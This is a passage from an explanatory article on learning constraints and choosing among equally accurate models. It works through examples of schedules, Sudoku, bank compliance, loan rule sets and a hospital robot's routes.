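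One of the problems is to construct a grid of zeros and ones with v rows. Each column must contain k ones, and any two rows must share ones in exactly λ columns. The examples with v = 6, k = 3 and λ = 2 have five ones in every row, while other sizes have different totals. The program finds that λ(v − 1)/(k − 1) equals the number of ones per row in every example, so it can apply the rule to sizes outside the examples.

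Examples of more sizes don't help if their source introduces the same unnecessary pattern at every size. In this problem, swapping two rows of a valid grid gives another valid grid, but all the example grids had their rows and columns in sorted order. The program therefore learned two ordering rules that reflect how the examples were selected but that valid grids don't have to follow.

Simonis tested the program on 15 problems, and it classified every test case correctly. But it had missed a real constraint in one of them, a chess puzzle. Pieces in this puzzle can attack each other through repeated knight's moves, which the program's menu of constraints could not express. By chance, none of the test cases depended on the missing rule. The error showed only when the program generated new solutions and most of them were invalid.

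Generating new solutions is a valuable test because it can expose cases that the learned rules allow but the real ones forbid. A record of permitted behaviour can't reveal these mistakes.

### Learning from what users write

A user who rejects a film recommendation may add "I wanted something from the 90s", which is far more informative than a plain "no" because it identifies the broken requirement. Bessiere and colleagues point out that QuAcq2 could skip most of its search if users gave such answers. Balafas and colleagues describe LLMACQ, a program that uses a language model to extract the broken constraint from a user's explanation and needs far fewer questions than QuAcq2.

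The program may misread the comment and then search in the wrong place. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, therefore treat each extracted requirement as a proposal. Their program, TRACE, generates several suggestions that satisfy the proposed requirement. If the user's comments contradict the requirement, TRACE drops it. If the requirement survives a fixed number of tests, TRACE adopts it and looks for the next one.

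Reading comments can greatly reduce the number of proposals to test, which then grows roughly in proportion to K/p instead of H. Here H is the number of candidate requirements, K is the number of real requirements, and p is the chance that an informative comment yields a missing one. If H is 1,000, K is 4 and p is one half, K/p is 8. The proof assumes that the candidates include all the real requirements and that the program never extracts a false one. In a film recommendation test, TRACE's final suggestion succeeded 73% of the time with a limit of 20 suggestions and 86% with a limit of 60. The best results for the other methods were 42% and 48%.

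TRACE is designed to find something the user will accept, which is easier than finding out what the user requires. If a user wants any film from the 1990s, TRACE might propose the additional requirement that the film be a comedy and test it by suggesting comedies from the 1990s. The user would have no reason to complain, so TRACE would adopt a requirement the user never had. Li and colleagues' theory allows for this by treating an unnecessary requirement as harmless if at least one ideal choice still satisfies it. To find out whether the user insists on comedies, TRACE would have to suggest a drama. Balafas and colleagues' method similarly tests each rule with a case that breaks it.

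### Evidence that doesn't come from questions

Another way to correct a rule set is to show it to someone and ask for a counterexample, a case the rules get wrong. Tsouros and Stergiou consider this impractical for most users, who would have to compare the whole rule set with a constraint they can't state themselves. Counterexamples can also come from using the rules in practice. Bessiere, De Raedt and colleagues (2015), in *The Inductive Constraint Programming Loop*, propose a system that applies its own schedules, observes the results and revises its constraints. If a hospital schedule fails in practice, a constraint was missing or too loose. A rule that is too strict is harder to detect this way, because the system never tries the schedules the rule wrongly forbids. Demonstrations of new tasks can expose some overly strict rules, as a trip along the top row of the 3×3 grid could.

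Qadri and colleagues propose a way to separate an obstacle from the wider zone in which a crash has become inevitable. They would learn a constraint from each of several different vehicles and keep only the states that all the constraints mark as unsafe. They leave testing this for future work. In the earlier example, the truck needed 80 metres to stop and the car 40, so the overlap is the zone within 40 metres of the wall. Adding a vehicle that stops in 20 metres would shrink this to 20. The overlap can't be narrower than the most agile vehicle's stopping distance, so adding more trucks would not improve it. If the constraint learned from one vehicle misses part of an obstacle, the overlap misses it too.

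The bank could break the link between new accounts and online applications by asking a random selection of new customers to open their accounts at a branch. If the desk still flags their large payments, it can't be relying on the online application. Random selection matters because customers who choose a branch may differ in other ways that affect the desk's decisions, such as their line of business.

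Stated reasons can settle questions that no test case can. For example, each of the two Sudoku-setters could say which diagonal they meant. But people can be wrong about their own rules. A clerk may sincerely say that only account age matters while also being stricter with online applications. It therefore helps to use the stated reason to predict the clerk's decision in a new case, then check whether the prediction was right.

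### Active learning with Rashomon sets

Active learning methods choose which cases to have labelled. One common approach trains a committee of models and requests labels for the cases on which they disagree most. Usually the models differ because each is trained on a random part of the data. *REALITrees* (Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) instead uses every decision tree in the Rashomon set as the committee, so each disagreement is between trees that fit the existing labels nearly equally well.

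Each tree's vote has a weight proportional to e^(−β × loss), so trees that fit better count for more, and β controls how much more. If p is the weighted share of trees that flag a case, the program chooses the case with the highest entropy:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This value is 1 when the vote is evenly split and 0 when it is unanimous. After each new label, the program recomputes the Rashomon set and repeats the vote.

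Duplicate trees can distort the vote. Suppose 98 trees are different wordings of "large and online", and two are wordings of "large and new". If all have similar weights, the vote on a large payment from a new account opened at a branch is 98 to 2, with an entropy of only 0.14. The program would choose a case with a 70 to 30 split first, because its entropy is 0.88, and might never query the case that separates the two rules. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) avoids this by keeping one tree for each distinct pattern of predictions. The two rules would then get one vote each, and the entropy would be 1.

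Nguyen and colleagues keep trees that make identical predictions because they regard a large number of similar trees as evidence for the predictions those trees share. That inference is doubtful, since the number of trees that express the same predictions depends on which features the analyst includes. Weighting trees by fit doesn't solve the problem, because trees with identical predictions make the same number of mistakes and differ in loss only if they differ in size.

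In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on simulated data and 20 real datasets, the method still learned faster than committees built from random variation, especially when a moderate share of the labels was wrong. But the tests measured the accuracy of predictions, not whether the program recovered the rule behind the labels.

The program is also limited to cases in an existing pool, so if that pool had the same gap as the bank's log, the program could never separate "large and new" from "large and online". QuAcq2 avoids this limitation by constructing its own cases, but some of them may be so unusual that nobody knows the answer.

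### Wrong answers

Most constraint acquisition methods assume that every answer is correct. This is unrealistic when a person answers hundreds of questions. Someone who makes a mistake 1% of the time would give about eight wrong answers to the 808 questions in the Sudoku test.

A single wrong answer can permanently eliminate the real rule. In the schedule example, the real rule was that B and D can't work together. If the manager had mistakenly said "yes" to A, B and D, QuAcq2 would have deleted that rule and concluded that C and D can't work together. The first four answers would have been the same as when the real rule was a limit of three people a day, so they couldn't be used to determine whether the manager had made a mistake or the menu was incomplete.

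*Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (2026) describes FastCA, a program that tests every candidate rule and keeps going despite wrong answers. A wrong "yes" may delete a real rule, and a wrong "no" may keep an unnecessary one. The paper calls this robust because the process still finishes, but the learned rules may be wrong. Balafas and colleagues' method is less affected by a wrong "no", since it usually needs several "no" answers before it accepts a pattern, but a wrong "yes" deletes a pattern immediately.

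Repeating a question helps if mistakes are independent. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the respondent misunderstands the question the same way each time. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) studies the harder case where asking again brings the same response. It distinguishes a "limited" respondent, who leaves some questions unanswered, from a "malicious" one, who answers some wrongly, perhaps through misunderstanding or annoyance. A method that can handle wrong answers can also handle missing ones, by filling each gap with a guess.

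A better check is to ask about a different case that tests the same rule, because a misunderstanding about one example may not carry over to another. Any check like this requires more questions. In an experiment in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (2023), the number of questions needed to learn a simple pattern rose with the share of wrong answers.

### Questions without a settled answer

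Sometimes the respondent has never decided how to treat a case, rather than having made a mistake about it. Suppose no customer has ever opened a new account at the bank's branch, and an analyst asks the compliance desk whether it would flag a large payment from a new account. Six members of staff say yes and four say no. Taking the majority answer would rule out one of the two rival rule sets, but the split may mean that the desk has no common rule for such cases.

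Searching for informative questions makes this more likely. The log already shows how the desk treats ordinary payments, so the questions that best separate the remaining rule sets tend to be about unusual payments, which staff are least likely to have thought about.

A program that accepts only "yes" or "no" forces people to invent an answer when they don't have one. If it also accepts "undecided", it can keep both rule sets in the version space and move on to another question. It then can't converge on one rule set unless later answers settle the matter, but that result is accurate if the desk's intention doesn't cover the case.

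The question can also prompt the desk to choose a rule. Staff may discuss the new accounts, agree to flag their large payments and do so from then on. Their answer is then good evidence about future payments, but it doesn't show which rule they had in mind when they made the decisions in the log.

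## What should be reported or done when rivals remain?

Analysts often have to stop asking questions while several rule sets remain, because informed staff have other work and decisions can't wait. A lender, for example, may have applications to decide this week. The analyst then has to describe the remaining rule sets, and someone has to decide how to act on them.

### A report on four loan rule sets

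Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past loans and wants a short rule set for refusing applicants who are likely to default. The analyst allows at most two rules from a menu of five and finds four rule sets with similar accuracy. All four refuse anyone who recently missed a payment, and each adds one more rule:

- Set 1 refuses people with high debt and a short credit history.
- Set 2 refuses people with high debt and a new job.
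- Set 3 refuses people with a short credit history and a new job.
- Set 4 refuses only people with all three problems.

The 100 borrowers who missed a payment had none of the other problems.

| Borrowers | Loans | Defaults | Who refuses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed payment | 100 | 70 | all four sets |
| high debt, short history and new job | 20 | 15 | all four sets |
| high debt and short history | 40 | 21 | Set 1 |
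| high debt and new job | 40 | 20 | Set 2 |
| short history and new job | 40 | 19 | Set 3 |
| everyone else | 760 | 60 | no set |

A useful report on these rule sets fits on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Records | 1,000 loans with 205 defaults; nothing on people the lender turned away |
| Model class | at most two rules from a menu of five |
| Loss | share of loans predicted wrongly |
| Tolerance | 0.5 percentage points above the best error, 15.3% |
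| Search | all 16 possible rule sets checked, so the list is complete for this menu |
| Members | Sets 1 to 4, with errors of 15.3%, 15.5%, 15.7% and 15.5%; no two are equivalent |
| Rule in every member | refuse after a missed payment |
| Same decision from every member | 880 loans |
| Different decisions | 120 loans, in three groups of 40 |
| Member in use | Set 1, because staff can't reliably check when someone started a job |

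A report should list shared rules separately from shared decisions. All four sets refuse the 20 borrowers with three problems, but they don't all use the same rule. At a tolerance of 1.2 points, even this agreement would disappear, because the rule about missed payments would qualify on its own.

The search entry should include how the analyst varied the models, and it matters most when the list of rivals is incomplete. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* found, on artificial data, more conflict among predictions from 200 trees trained on different resamples than from 10,000 trained on the same sample.

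An individual applicant doesn't need to see every equally accurate rule set. Hsu and Calmon prove that for a decision with two possible outcomes, at most two of these rule sets are needed to capture the full spread of predictions for one person. If the rule sets disagree about an applicant, the lender could show her one that approves her and one that refuses her.

The last entry should also record what kind of choice it was. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish choices developers make because they know the effect, those they make because everyone else makes them, and those they make at random. Readers need to know if the reason was "We used the default settings", even though that is less flattering than the entry about job dates.

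Someone who only wants to draw a conclusion may not have to choose among the rival models. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) recommends a multiverse analysis, in which the analyst keeps every model that passes the checks and reports how the conclusion changes across them.

### Choosing a member for a reason

Once a program has listed the good models, it can loop through them to find the best one by any second criterion, as *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* points out. This helps when people can't state all their requirements in advance. Usually, an expert objects to a rule, the analyst reformulates the problem and trains again, and the expert finds something else to object to. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* describes this cycle as a bottleneck. With a full list, the expert can browse the models instead. The tool TimberTrek, for example, displays the 1,365 best small trees for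 COMPAS on a single screen.

The second criterion can be whether a model honours advice that the lender has already given. In AIhub's *Studying multiplicity* (2026), the researcher Prakhar Ganesh argues that a lender should choose its next model partly on this basis. Suppose the lender used Set 2 last year, refused a woman with all three problems, and told her to apply again once her job was no longer new. Sets 2, 3 and 4 would then approve her, but Set 1 would still refuse her, which gives the lender a reason against choosing Set 1 that its accuracy doesn't show.

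Having an expert choose takes time, and the records can't be used to catch the expert's mistakes, because every option fits the records about equally well. If the expert wrongly believes that new jobs are harmless, Set 1 will seem to confirm that belief. Ganesh and colleagues also warn that a firm can search for a model that scores well on a fairness measure without treating people more fairly. A reason the firm wrote down before it saw the options is more credible than one it found afterwards.

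### Voting, or asking a person

A majority vote approves all three contested groups, since three of the four sets approve each one. It therefore makes the same decisions as Set 4 and has the same 15.5% error. Voting can improve accuracy when models make different mistakes, but here it is equivalent to choosing Set 4. The result can also change if the list contains the same rule set in several wordings, each counted as a separate vote.

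The lender could instead send contested cases to a person. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* proposes a conflict ratio for this, defined as the share of good models that disagree with the majority. It runs from 0 to 0.5, and each of the 120 contested borrowers has a ratio of 0.25. If the lender refers everyone above 0.2, the rule sets decide the other 880 cases and get 95 wrong, an error rate of 10.8%.

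This apparent large improvement on 15.3% doesn't count mistakes on the 120 referred cases, which someone still has to decide. A reviewer who sees only the same records will make at least 58 mistakes, bringing the total to at least 153, which is Set 1's total. Referral helps if the reviewer can learn something new, for example by calling the employer. If that cut the reviewer's mistakes to 30, the total error rate would fall to 12.5%.

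*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that sending unstable medical cases to human reviewers eliminates measurable multiplicity. This is close to true by definition, since the unstable cases are the ones on which the models disagree. The study did not assess whether referral improved clinicians' decisions or patients' outcomes. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* combines voting with abstention, letting a group of models vote and withholding a prediction when they disagree too much.

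The researchers who proposed the conflict ratio suggest that providers of high-risk systems give their customers a tool for calculating it. They cite the EU AI Act's references to accuracy for "specific persons", but the full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that group figures are enough. The researchers acknowledge that asking customers to refer high-conflict cases to people goes beyond the Act.

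### Editing the models until they agree

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) presents three methods that change the models' predictions instead of choosing among the models. The models predict probabilities, and the methods use a validation set of labelled cases held back from training.

Pairwise reconciliation starts with the two models that disagree most. Suppose that for one group of validation loans, model M puts the chance of default at 60% and model J puts it at 30%. In fact 40% of the group defaulted, and the average prediction of all the models is 45%. M is further from the truth, so the program corrects M by

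z = λ × (actual rate − M's prediction) + (1 − λ) × (average prediction − M's prediction)

With λ at ½, z is ½ × (−20) + ½ × (−15) = −17.5 points, which moves M to 42.5%. If this improves M's accuracy enough on the validation loans, the program applies the same shift to new applicants for whom M exceeds J by more than a set margin. Then it moves on to the next pair.

Local patching works on one model at a time. For each new case, it finds similar validation cases, and if most of the model's errors on them are in the same direction, it shifts the prediction to compensate. Outlier correction changes the training labels. It relabels someone who defaulted as "repaid" when the average model confidently predicts repayment.

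Haghighat and colleagues tested these methods on four datasets, each time with the 25 best models from a varied pool. Reconciliation alone cut the rate of disagreement by between 90.5% and 99.8%. The table shows how accuracy changed relative to averaging the 25 predictions.

| Method | Adult (income) | COMPAS (reoffending) | Folk Mobility | Folk Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random model for each case | −0.95% | −3.29% | −1.17% | −4.16% |
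| Majority vote | +0.07% | +0.12% | −0.76% | −0.54% |
| Best single model | +0.37% | +0.43% | −0.06% | +2.61% |
| Pairwise reconciliation | +0.28% | −0.73% | +0.99% | +2.58% |
| All three methods | +0.25% | −0.74% | +0.91% | +2.42% |

The fall in disagreement is a weak test of the procedure, because the procedure pulls the models towards their average before measuring how far apart they are. Accuracy is a better test, and the best single model had the highest accuracy on three of the four datasets. Reconciliation therefore makes predictions more consistent with little downside, but it does not generally improve accuracy.

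Haghighat and colleagues say local patching also brings predictions closer to the outcomes of similar cases. But on their measure, a simple majority vote beat all of their methods on all four datasets. The measure averages absolute errors, which favors overconfident predictions. If 70% of similar borrowers default, predicting 70% for each gives an average error of 0.42, while predicting 100% gives only 0.30.

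The edited models are also harder to read, because each is now one of the analyst's original rule sets plus a long list of numerical shifts. Haghighat and colleagues suggest training one simple model to imitate the final predictions. This gives the lender a readable rule set, though it may differ from every one the analyst found.

### When every member is wrong together

All four rule sets approve the 760 borrowers in the last group, 60 of whom defaulted. Suppose 50 of those 60 had guaranteed a relative's debt, which the lender never asks about. All four sets lack this variable, so their agreement does not prove that a borrower will repay. Because they agree, no case in the group goes to a reviewer.

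Reconciliation can't repair this, since it acts only where models differ. Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on local patching to catch shared errors. But patching looks for errors among similar records, and the lender may not have recorded anything the guarantors have in common. Outlier correction could make matters worse. If the models confidently predict repayment for the guarantors, it will relabel their defaults as repayments and erase the best clue that the application form is missing a question. It could also relabel a genuine but rare exception in a compliance desk's log.

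### Should chance decide?

Picking one of the four rule sets at random for each applicant would give everyone in the contested groups a 25% chance of refusal. The expected error would be 15.5%, the average of the four sets' errors.

The argument for doing this concerns many lenders at once. Suppose ten lenders all use Set 1. All ten then refuse a person with high debt and a short history, although three equally good rule sets would approve her. If each lender independently draws one of the four sets at random, the chance that all ten refuse her is (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million. Ganesh and colleagues call the uniform result outcome homogenization. They cite Creel and Hellman (2022), who argue that arbitrariness in hiring is not in itself a moral or legal wrong, and that one standard imposed across a whole sector may be worse.

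There are also good arguments against choosing a rule set at random. An applicant who asks why the lender refused her deserves a better answer than the result of a draw. If the lender draws again for each application, she can keep applying until she gets a favourable set, so the lender would have to fix the draw for each person. Singh and Castillo note that a randomly chosen set may also be much more discriminatory than the fairest one. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) concludes that developers should look for fair models deliberately. Ganesh and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Meyer and others, which found that people are strongly averse to randomized decisions.

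Random choice makes most sense when many organisations would otherwise copy one another and an applicant can try several of them. This justification does not apply to a single court or hospital.

### Opportunity or arbitrary treatment?

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* says that the Rashomon effect causes both "magic and consternation, but mostly magic". It argues that people can get a model that is simpler, fairer or closer to expert knowledge without giving up accuracy. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) also discuss opportunities, but they see a "crisis of justifiability" too, as quoted by Haghighat and colleagues. A lender has trouble justifying a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. Ganesh and colleagues, borrowing an earlier comparison, liken this to a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin.

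Supporters of the optimistic view can reply that the alternatives exist whether or not anyone lists them. A lender that trains only one model makes the same arbitrary choice without noticing. Listing the alternatives at least gives the lender a chance to choose one for a reason.

The critics' best answer is that a reason for choosing a model may not be a reason for what happens to a particular person. The lender chose Set 1 over the other three sets because job dates are unreliable. That doesn't explain why it should refuse the 40 borrowers with high debt and short histories, 19 of whom repaid, so the refusal is as arbitrary to them as before.

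This answer seems right, and it limits what selection can achieve. A second criterion justifies the choice of model if that criterion matters to the decision, but applicants on whom the models disagree still have a complaint. The complaint is more serious when they have fewer alternatives. Ganesh and colleagues point out that a job seeker can apply to other companies, while people facing a legal or medical decision usually have only one chance.

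### Equally good for whom?

The loan report also assumed a single set of records. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) studies organisations that train a model together without sharing their data. It gives three ways to decide whether models are equally good: by average performance across all the organisations, by performance at a minimum share of the organisations, or separately at each one.

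Their worked example uses three organisations and a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points. The table gives the difference in accuracy between two models, in percentage points.

| Models compared | Organisation 1 (1,000 cases) | Organisation 2 (500 cases) | Organisation 3 (500 cases) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

On average, models 1 and 2 are equally good, but models 2 and 3 are not. Organisation 2 would accept both pairs as equally good, and organisation 3 would accept neither.

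The problem also appeared in their experiments. They trained 400 candidate models for each setting and, in the main tests, divided the data among 20 simulated organisations. For a dataset on American incomes, no Rashomon set met the tolerance at 90% of the organisations, even with an allowed difference of four percentage points. Models that are equally good overall can therefore perform meaningfully worse for some participants.

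Another of their findings is doubtful. They found that discrepancy, the largest share of decisions that switching to another good model could change, was much higher on pooled data than under their federated definitions. They conclude that the federated definitions make predictions less volatile, but the gap could come entirely from their federated formula, which takes the largest contribution from any one organisation instead of adding the contributions up. If a model differs from the baseline on 10% of cases at each of 20 equally sized organisations, discrepancy is 10%, but the formula gives 0.5%.

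A report should therefore state whose records defined the set. In lending, borrowers also have an interest in the answer, and they may give wrongful refusals more weight than the lender's loss function does.

### Forbid what any rival forbids, or only what all forbid?

The lender could also combine its four rule sets by refusing every applicant whom any set refuses, or only those whom all four refuse. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) calls such policies "default-bad" and "default-good", from the applicant's point of view. *Cross-model Fairness* (2022) proposes the second, which gives each person the better outcome if any equally good model would.

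| Policy | People refused | Refused but would repay | Approved but default | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if any set refuses | 240 | 95 | 60 | 15.5% |
| Refuse only if all sets refuse | 120 | 35 | 120 | 15.5% |

The two policies are equally accurate, yet one refuses twice as many people. The lender can't choose between them on accuracy, so it has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

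With constraints, the consequences of choosing the wrong rule set are often more unequal. Suppose a hospital robot can deliver medicine through the ward, the kitchen, the lobby or the yard, and three rule sets fit the record of past deliveries.

| | Ward | Kitchen | Lobby | Yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set A | forbidden | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Rule set B | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
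| Rule set C | forbidden | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| Cautious: forbid what any rival forbids | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| Permissive: forbid only what all rivals forbid | forbidden | allowed | allowed | allowed |

If B is the real constraint, the cautious policy needlessly keeps the robot out of the lobby, and the permissive policy lets it into the forbidden kitchen. If A is the real constraint, the permissive policy is exactly right and the cautious one rules out two good routes.

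As long as the real constraint is among the rivals, the cautious policy never allows a forbidden route and the permissive policy never blocks an allowed one. Both guarantees fail if the real constraint is missing. If the hospital also bans robots from the yard in icy weather and no rival includes that rule, even the cautious policy will still allow the robot into the icy yard.

Extra wordings of the same constraint don't affect either policy, which is an advantage over voting. But each new rival can only make the cautious policy stricter and the permissive policy looser. For the 32 Sudoku rule sets, the cautious policy allows 48 grids instead of the true 288, and the permissive policy forbids nothing because the empty rule set is among the rivals.

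If builders close the yard, the cautious policy leaves the robot no route, although A still allows two and B and C allow one each. This happens whenever every available action violates at least one of the rival rule sets. Stopping is sensible if delay is harmless, but a patient may need the medicine soon.

The quickest remedy is to ask a staff member about the kitchen or the lobby, since a single "yes" is enough. If nobody answers, the robot's operators have to weigh the risks. Suppose they think B has a 10% chance of being the real constraint and C has a 30% chance. The kitchen is the better route unless breaking the rule there would be more than three times as harmful as breaking it in the lobby. Those probabilities have to come from knowledge of the hospital, because all three rule sets fit the delivery record equally well.
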